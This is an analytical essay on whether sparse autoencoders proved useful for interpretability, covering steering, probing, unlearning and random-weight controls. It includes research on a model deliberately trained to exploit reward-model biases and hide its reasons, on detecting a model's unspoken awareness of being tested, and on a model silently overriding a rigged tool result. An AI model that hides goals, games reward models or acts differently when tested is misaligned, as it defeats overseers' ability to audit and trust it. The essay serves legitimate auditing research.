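A method can be poor at detecting a concept and still be good at producing it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both, using two Gemma models and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website where language models have written a short description of each latent. Another language model then wrote texts with and without each concept, including tricky ones that use a related word in a different sense.

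In the detection test, the difference between average activations scored an AUROC of 0.942 and a linear probe scored 0.940. The SAE latent whose description matched the concept scored 0.695, which is a bad result, especially since the concepts came from the SAEs' own descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the latent using each concept's 144 training examples, the score rose to 0.917. So the SAEs usually had a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but choosing by description selected the wrong one. Even with the better latent, SAEs only matched a classifier that counts words, which scored 0.914.

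For steering, a language model gave each answer a mark from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent response that mentions baseball but doesn't address the question scores 0.

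Averaged over the four layers, telling the model to include the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, scored 0.615. The difference between average activations scored 0.239, SAEs 0.165 and linear probes 0.098. Linear probes were therefore worse than SAEs for steering, though they were among the best methods for detection. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post recalled finding in 2023 that linear probes classify well but don't give useful directions for steering, whereas differences between averages work for both. That comparison left out SAEs because researchers were only just starting to use them, and nobody added them later.

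Wu and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs performed poorly partly because of the quality of the descriptions. Two later papers argue that the descriptions account for most of the poor performance.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to the input from latents that affect the output. One latent is highly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a latent linked to "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, although that latent wasn't active on the word. Few latents both respond to the input and affect the output, and people usually choose latents by looking at what activates them.

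To address this, they gave each latent an output score. They amplified the latent while the model processed a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measured how likely the model became to produce the words that the latent's direction promotes. This took one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. They then discarded latents with low scores and repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma model.

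| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues with no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

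Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their rerun without the filter already scored much higher than the original. Compared with that rerun, the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from different instructions or from instability in the language model that does the scoring. The same method scored 0.140 for one team and 0.387 for another, so the other methods, whose figures come from the original paper, might also have scored higher in a rerun.

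The filter also removes concepts. In a separate random sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 excluded about 60% of them. The SAE's average therefore covers only the concepts on which it was likely to do well, while the other methods' averages cover all of them. A fair comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain. The results show that many latents can steer well and that finding them takes little compute, but not that someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept should use an SAE.

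In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents using topic tags instead of descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that are often active on posts with a particular tag and rarely on others. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but below prompting. Because a description can match what activates a latent without matching what the latent does, they had also filtered the latents by output score. To their surprise, removing this filter made little difference.

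This is good evidence that SAEs can do more than the descriptions had suggested. But the pipeline needs a large collection of labelled posts, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need labels. It also keeps only the concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, so it has the same selection problem as the work by Arad and colleagues. Casper had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's steering demonstrations in 2024.

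Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to study a model's internals, but much less if someone just wants the model to talk about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as a form of controlled damage, more useful in research than in a product.

Researchers are still working out how to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is consistently not the best way to steer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the directions of neighbouring latents partly predict how hard one must push a latent to get a given effect. Their predictions separated easy latents from hard ones with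 an AUROC of 0.610 to 0.822, depending on the condition, and were less accurate in deep layers. Such predictions would save some trial and error, but researchers are still far from being able to pick a concept, find its latent and increase it to get the effect they want.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The earliest of the four tests, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, October 2024), tried to make a model forget knowledge useful in making biological weapons. It used 1,273 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for that knowledge. One small Gemma model answered 44% correctly, partly by guessing, so the paper kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options. A model that always picks option A would be right in only 6 of the 24 orders.

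One latent responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect on the answer. Forcing it instead to about −20 wherever it was active made the model switch to a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. This did very little damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text. The intervention worked in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer choices.

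To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues used 10 to 50 latents at once on a newer Gemma model. They compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method that trains the model to change its activations on dangerous text while keeping them the same on ordinary text. Both methods could make the model fail a similar number of the dangerous questions. The SAE method harmed the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but harmed its predictions on web text less. Overall, the researchers judged the SAE method's side effects to be similar or larger, and thought that SAEs or the way people intervene on them would have to improve a lot.

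RMU, the baseline, also has problems. After RMU, the older model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. Other researchers had also recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. The SAE method leaves the knowledge in the model too, because it changes activations and not weights.

Farrell and colleagues also ran a control experiment that bears more directly on what the latents mean. They used the chosen latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of random latents. This worked much worse in the newer model, so the directions mattered there. In the older model, it worked about as well as using the chosen latents' own directions. The chosen latents in that model apparently detected biology questions, and almost any large disturbance would have made the model answer them incorrectly.

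Researchers are still working on using SAEs for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports success with a version that fixes latents at chosen values only when certain conditions are met. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) is a more recent attempt.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson from the probing results. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, sparse probes on an SAE's latents might not generalise much better than ordinary probes, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts.

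Sparsity can make a probe worse at generalising even when nothing is wrong with the SAE's latents. Suppose a perfect SAE has one latent for danger and one for role play. In the training data, the danger latent is active on 85% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The role-play latent is active on 90% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, because most of the jailbreaks involve role play. A probe limited to one latent will use the role-play latent, since the difference is 90 percentage points instead of 80. It will then fail on jailbreaks that don't involve role play. A linear probe can use both latents, so it keeps some of its accuracy on those jailbreaks.

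After their experiment, Smith and colleagues said they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. Kantamneni and colleagues also accept that the model's "true" concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed out that the model's concept might differ from the researchers'. Perhaps the model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the dataset defines it. An SAE that accurately captured schmarmful intent would predict the dataset's labels less well than a probe trained on them, but it would tell you more about the model. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse.

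Nanda replied that a close second would have been fine, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE is bad. If people want to justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda also had reasons beyond this experiment for changing course. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had known flaws such as feature absorption, and the few successes seemed contrived or were cases of discovery.

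Marks seems right that losing to a linear probe is weak evidence about whether latents are real concepts. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on sparse probes. The probes on the SAE's reconstruction could use every latent and still lost 0.048 out of distribution. A complete decomposition would have lost nothing, so this is evidence against completeness. The "living room" latent and the jump from 0.695 to 0.917 in *AxBench* are evidence against the claim that latents match their descriptions, but neither shows that the underlying directions are meaningless. The steering results mainly concern whether people can find the right latent, and later papers have recovered a good part of what SAEs seemed to have lost there.

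Nanda's appeal to many results is also weaker than it sounds. All four tests used Gemma models and relied at least partly on Gemma Scope, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected every one. Three of the four also shared researchers. Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the Google DeepMind one, and Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with SAEs from a different team, which makes it less likely that a flaw in Gemma Scope explains those results. And as Smith and colleagues argue, if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find a task on which they clearly beat other methods.

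Marks concluded from the same results that when a simple classifier does a job as well as an SAE, the job may never have needed interpretability. If so, the result is a reason to expect less from the whole field. Marks also conceded that many people had hoped SAEs would describe a model exhaustively and accurately, and that they should probably change their minds a lot. Marks had never expected this of SAEs, and thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague and incomplete version should already be useful.

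So Marks wanted a different test, in which people read the descriptions of latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. This approach could help when nobody can collect data that separate the right cue from a misleading one. Marks and others had tried it on a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, and had removed its reliance on gender without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thought the approach could work where no such simple fix exists. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often in practice, since people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data instead.

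## What SAEs returned where nobody had labelled examples

The tests on known concepts didn't measure how well SAEs find things that nobody has thought to look for, the job they seemed best suited to. SAEs have had successes there, which count in favour of having explored them. But they didn't reliably help in the most demanding comparison, an audit of a model with a hidden goal, and simpler methods can do some of the same work.

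### Removing a cue without labels for it

A classifier can learn the wrong thing if an irrelevant cue always accompanies the right answer in its training data. The usual remedies need labelled examples in which the cue and the right answer don't occur together. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to address the problem without such examples. This is the occupation experiment that Marks later cited in the argument about probing.

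They trained a linear classifier on the activations of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men, "nurse" for women) 87.4% of the time. A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time.

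The first step of their method, SHIFT, is to find the latents on which the classifier relies. One could set each latent to zero and see how much the classifier's loss changes, but each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, so this would take far too many runs. Marks and colleagues estimated the change from the slope of the loss instead:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,(0 - a)$$

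Here *a* is the latent's value. If that value is 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit the latent increases, the slope is −0.3 and the estimate is −0.3 × (0 − 2) = 0.6. Removing the latent would raise the loss by 0.6, so the classifier depends on it. Because the slope can change as the latent goes to zero, they measured the slope at ten points.

This gave them 67 latents. They read the texts that activate each one, looked at which words it makes more likely, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the person's profession. Some of these promoted language associated with women. They set all 55 to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

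| Method | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Removing 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Probe that sees only similarities to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
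| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier that had seen balanced data. When the researchers used gender labels to choose which 55 latents to remove, accuracy on profession was also 88.5%, so reading the latents worked about as well as having the labels. They couldn't use SHIFT with neurons, because essentially none were interpretable. The advantage over neurons that SAEs had shown in 2023 therefore had a practical use. Casper and Greenblatt, two of the people asking for practical tests, had discussed the ideas behind this experiment with the researchers.

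But deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too, as Marks later acknowledged, and also requires no gender labels. Someone does have to realise that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to work even when nobody knows what the problem is. The experiment didn't really test this, because the people judging the latents had built the dataset. Even someone who hadn't built it could have read a dozen of the training biographies and noticed that all the nurses were women. A better test would use a cue that is hard to spot in the text, and judges who don't know what it is.

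### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and other researchers set a problem more like this. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden goal, and teams of researchers tried to find out what the goal was.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model got its goal. The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in how reward models score answers. Noticing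 a resulting behaviour, such as adding chocolate to odd recipes, is not enough.

Success depended heavily on access to the training data, so it is hard to tell how much the SAEs contributed. Trenton Bricken and others later gave the same problem to auditing agents, language models that investigate another model on their own. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

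They ran a new version with SAEs trained only on general text. They also tried a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. An NLA uses the same idea as an SAE, except that the activation passes through a few paragraphs of text instead of a few active latents.

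The auditing agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also talk to the model. The researchers varied which other tools it had:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an SAE | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | The agent could find the hidden goal |
| Early training text only, including the invented study | No reliable gain | No gain, because search alone did well |
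| All training data | No reliable gain | More frequent success |

Agents given only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents given all the data did worse because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly looked there. So a team with the right data and an ordinary search tool could probably have won the original game without an SAE, although results from agents are only indirect evidence about human teams.

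The SAEs revealed individual symptoms, including a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them, which was exploiting a reward model. The NLA often labelled such behaviour as a known reward-model bias. It mainly helped the agent explain the symptoms, and didn't significantly increase the number the agent found.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on text about the invented study, whereas the SAE was trained from scratch on general text. An auditor of a real model could use this advantage too, but some of the NLA's success may come from that earlier training rather than from the activations. The explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers had developed NLAs themselves, and they changed the grading rules to give credit for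 evidence from inside the model. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

### A replacement with a familiar weakness

An NLA's output is easier to read than a list of latents, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it often contains false claims about the input text, and that further training doesn't make them less frequent. For a text about Korean history, for example, one NLA's output included a historical source that the text doesn't mention. The researchers advise people to trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

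*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more worrying result. Training usually starts from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. When the researchers started from entirely implausible statements instead, the NLA rebuilt activations almost as accurately as before, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, just as it didn't guarantee that an SAE had found the right latents. But the team that introduced NLAs compared them with other tools on a practical task in its first paper on them, so people learned early that NLAs had at least one use.

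NLAs also take a lot of computation to run. They write about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Encoding an activation with an SAE takes far less, so SAEs may remain useful for monitoring large amounts of text even if NLAs prove better for close investigation.

### Finding clues in data

The position paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts also suggests looking for gains in comparisons between groups of texts. If a latent is much more active in one group than in another, its description is a hypothesis about how the groups differ, and nobody has to think of that difference first.

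Kantamneni and colleagues found latents for punctuation and ungrammatical text that led to hypotheses of this kind, though only the latent for ungrammatical text did better than an ordinary probe. Their study was designed to test something else, so it shows that SAEs can produce useful hypotheses, but not how often they do.

NLAs can do this too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. Probably nobody would have built a labelled dataset to find this problem.

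### Tracing what a model does

Researchers also wanted to know how latents work together. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that produces some behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", not "do". Circuits built from latents needed fewer than 100 parts to account for most of the model's performance on such tasks, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half.

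This comparison makes the SAEs look better than they were, because some of those parts were error terms, which contained everything an SAE had missed at one point in the model. When the researchers removed the error terms from the main pathway between layers, the model's performance fell sharply. They also cut the circuit down to 86 parts so that it was small enough to label by hand, but those parts accounted for only 21% of the performance.

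*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, describes another difficulty. A latent usually combines a very large number of neurons, so a circuit that includes all of them can become too large to study. The paper uses transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input, whereas SAEs rebuild activations at one point. Both have many latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

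*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a method developed from this one to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked to continue a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line by the end of the first. It was therefore planning ahead, although it produces only one token at a time.

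Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to find a similar plan in Claude Opus 4.6. They edited the NLA's description of the activation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt the activation from each description and steered the model with the difference. The model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Someone who already suspected planning could have tested for it with a linear probe. Nobody would have had to label examples by hand, because the model's next line shows which word it chose. But a probe would not have led anyone to look for planning in the first place, or shown how the plan affects the words before the rhyme. Those findings are a gain for the line of research that began with SAEs, although the SAE was only one step towards them.

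Researchers can also use tracing to check what an NLA suggests. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but researchers had rigged it to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Tracing supported this. A latent for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" when the model answered.

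### When people know what to look for

People who discover a behaviour often want to change it, and a simple method may be better for that. The best direction for suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested came from one pair of contrasting prompts, and Nanda describes the case as an influence on how to approach interpretability. When Anthropic's researchers later audited Opus 4.6, they again built steering directions by contrasting prompts that mention testing with matched prompts that don't.

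Detecting a model's awareness of being tested is a different problem, because the model may not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for this awareness in Opus 4.6, and found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never said that it suspected a test. They acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also detect it. Since awareness of being tested is now a known concept, comparing the NLA with a probe would be worthwhile.

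Even finding unknown behaviours may not require an SAE. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's own neurons, which need no extra training or labels. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

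Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If this is right, researchers didn't need SAEs to untangle activations in the first place. But that wouldn't make the choice to explore SAEs in 2023 unreasonable. The median neuron that Bricken and colleagues examined made no sense to a human annotator. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons with help from automated descriptions and a Claude agent, and nobody had an agent that capable in 2023.

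### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic was still using SAEs regularly in mid-2026. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool for studying behaviour that matters for safety. Researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying, and look for important latents active in it, such as ones for distress or being tested. They can then use these latents to monitor other transcripts or trace what caused the behaviour.

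The same update calls this work unwieldy. If a reply has 500 tokens and 50 latents are active on each, someone has to look through 25,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Three researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole reply before training the SAE, which would leave only 50 active latents per reply. A language model chose the averaged SAE's description of a reply over the ordinary SAE's 77% of the time. But it picked the right reply out of ten only 74% of the time using the averaged SAE's latents, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones. Both methods use SAEs, so these results don't show whether either beats a method without them.

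Anthropic has moved away from the larger ambition behind SAEs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be feasible. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

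Lindsey also gives reasons for the change in priorities that have little to do with the failings of SAEs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people need other ways to see what a model is thinking. Models have also been involved in real security incidents, and someone has to work out why. The change is therefore partly a response to a more urgent situation.

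### Which gains needed the large investment?

The gender experiment didn't depend on Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. It used a model with 70 million parameters, and the paper appeared two months before Anthropic's. A few people with modest computing resources could have run the experiment soon after the first SAE papers, and they could also have tried deleting the gendered words.

The finding about planning did require a model large enough to write rhyming verse. That is a good reason for one or two laboratories to have tried SAEs on large models. It is a much weaker reason for so many other researchers to have worked on SAEs, since the people who found the plan all worked at one company and had access to its model.

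SAEs also have to be large to help investigate a company's newest models. Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs even though they have other tools, which is evidence that SAEs help. But SAEs did not reliably improve results in the auditing comparison, where the researchers knew the right answer and could measure success.

NLAs are hard to credit to SAE research, even though they also learn by rebuilding activations. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed something similar in 2023, under the name Consistency Lens, so people didn't need the large SAEs of 2024 to think of it. NLAs would have been harder to build in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to write the summaries from which training starts, and some early runs without this step produced garbled text. A small team could still have tried the idea on the models of the time and found out how far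 it was from working.

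## What a tests-first protocol would have required in 2023

By the end of 2023, researchers could have compared SAEs with simpler methods on small open models, because the models, public labelled data and baseline methods they needed already existed. The table below gives a four-step protocol for that comparison. Nobody proposed this protocol at the time, and its pass marks are illustrative.

The basic idea had already been published five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) suggested using sparse probes to validate methods that take features out of superposition. They also hoped for a large library of labelled datasets for evaluating new unsupervised methods, and cited the Conjecture post as an example of such a method. Bricken and colleagues knew this work, and pointed out that some of their latents, such as one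 for "prime factors" and one for French, resembled neurons that Gurnee and colleagues had found.

| Step | Data and models | Compared with | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls | Ordinary text; Pythia models of several sizes | SAEs on a copy with random weights; SAEs with random directions; a second SAE with a different random start | Twice as many latents with a clear meaning beyond one token as in either random control; median correlation of 0.72 between the two SAEs |
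| 2. Known concepts | About 100 labelled tasks; the same models | Linear probes, sparse probes on neurons, word counts | Adding SAE probes to the toolkit raises average F1 by 0.01 |
| 3. Interventions | 20 concepts; a Pythia model with about a billion parameters | Steering with the difference between two prompts; LEACE | A larger effect for the same side effects on 15 of the 20 concepts |
| 4. Discovery | Text classifiers with a planted cue | The same search without an SAE | Five more successes in 12 searches |

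### Step 1: controls

If an SAE looks just as good on a network that has learned nothing, its results can't be evidence of what training taught the network. Adebayo and colleagues had used the same reasoning to test saliency maps. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied it to their one-layer model by shuffling the weights. Many latents then responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop, and they couldn't make much sense of the others.

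Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They also made a copy in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so nothing consistent was left to find. For each SAE, a language model explained 100 latents, then used the explanations to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the latent. In the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while scores for the noise copy were near chance.

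Part of the reason may be that text is already sparse. Suppose the vectors that enter a network are sums of a few concept directions, so that x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z holds the strength of each concept. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W then gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so an SAE may still be able to find it. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that this could happen. They also saw signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect explains their results.

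The latents from trained and random models did differ in another way. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads across different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here p_v is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token v. A latent active only on "span" has H = 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, H rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

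H alone would be a poor pass mark, because the noise copy also scored high on it. A good latent should respond to a range of tokens and have an explanation that predicts which ones, so Step 1 counts latents with a clear meaning beyond one token. Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement, so human annotators would do the counting, without knowing which SAE each latent comes from.

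A team that relied on automated scores in 2023 might have drawn the wrong conclusion from this control. Random weights scored relatively low in the smaller Pythia models, and the gap between random and trained weights narrowed only in the larger ones. The team could have tested the 70-million-parameter model, seen a clear gap and decided that the scores were safe to use at any size.

The required correlation between two SAEs comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found a median correlation of 0.72 between SAEs trained on two different transformers. Two SAEs trained on the same transformer should correlate at least as strongly.

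### Random directions

The remaining control uses the trained model but gives the SAE random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a harder version of the Conjecture experiment. In the harder version, they mixed 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions (32 per dimension instead of two), with 20 active at a time on average. Some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real text.

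All four SAE designs tested explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, Gao and colleagues' design, which keeps the k largest latents, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, that design recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. One of the other designs found 3 of the 3,200 directions in the same data.

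None of the four is the standard 2023 design, so it's unclear how well that design would have done. But researchers at the time could have repeated the Conjecture experiment with more directions. Its success with two directions per dimension was weak evidence about language models, on which Bricken and colleagues were already training SAEs with up to 256 latents per neuron.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B and held parts of them at or near random values. These are the results for one design in one layer:

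| SAE | Variation explained | Accuracy of a probe on one latent | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to a random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether someone can change one fact the model gives about a subject without changing others, for example changing the country it gives for Paris but not the language.

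Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline came close on all of them. The baseline that nearly matched the trained SAE at probing was far behind it at editing. Across several layers, models and designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

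The baseline that did best at editing is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions d has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r. It can therefore be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can choose u to point at a concept, which gives d a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept, or 30 times what chance would give.

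When the researchers raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.9, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and at 0.95 it fell to 0.68. With completely fixed directions it was about 0.56, so learning the directions seems to matter for editing. The probing scores show no such pattern, which suggests that a probe on one latent is a poor test of whether an SAE has learned good directions.

### Were the measures at fault?

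One could object that these studies reveal problems with the measures rather than with SAEs, and the researchers mostly agree. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also supports this objection. Chanin checked six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of them, both based on the work of Marks and colleagues, failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE trained for longer.

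Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation s, two single runs have to differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level. For a probe on one latent, using SAEBench's original five datasets, s was 0.009, so differences below about 0.035 could be noise. Korznikov and colleagues used this measure on the same layer of the same model, and their main probing result was a gap of 0.03. They averaged over three seeds, which helps, but the measure is still too noisy to show that two SAEs are equally good. The version of the test with the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues can detect a difference of 0.004.

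The objection doesn't explain the results on artificial data, where researchers know the true directions and can check for them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses larger and more realistic artificial data, in which some concepts tend to occur together and others form hierarchies. SAEs also did poorly at probing on this data, and good reconstruction still didn't guarantee good latents.

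The objection also weakens the original case for SAEs. If automated scores don't reliably distinguish a trained model from a random one, the high scores of 2023 were weaker evidence than they seemed. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions, but unlike Korznikov and colleagues in their later work, they didn't train an encoder to make the best use of those directions.

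A team that passed Step 1 could keep using interpretability scores to compare SAEs. A team that failed should stop citing the scores as evidence but still run Step 2, which doesn't depend on them. After a mixed result like that of Heap and colleagues, where the scores were similar but the latents were not, the team should rerun the controls with a different measure. Korznikov and colleagues recommend looking at the gap on each measure instead of giving one verdict. That is good advice for diagnosing an SAE, but a laboratory deciding whether to train a larger one also needs a rule for what to do next.

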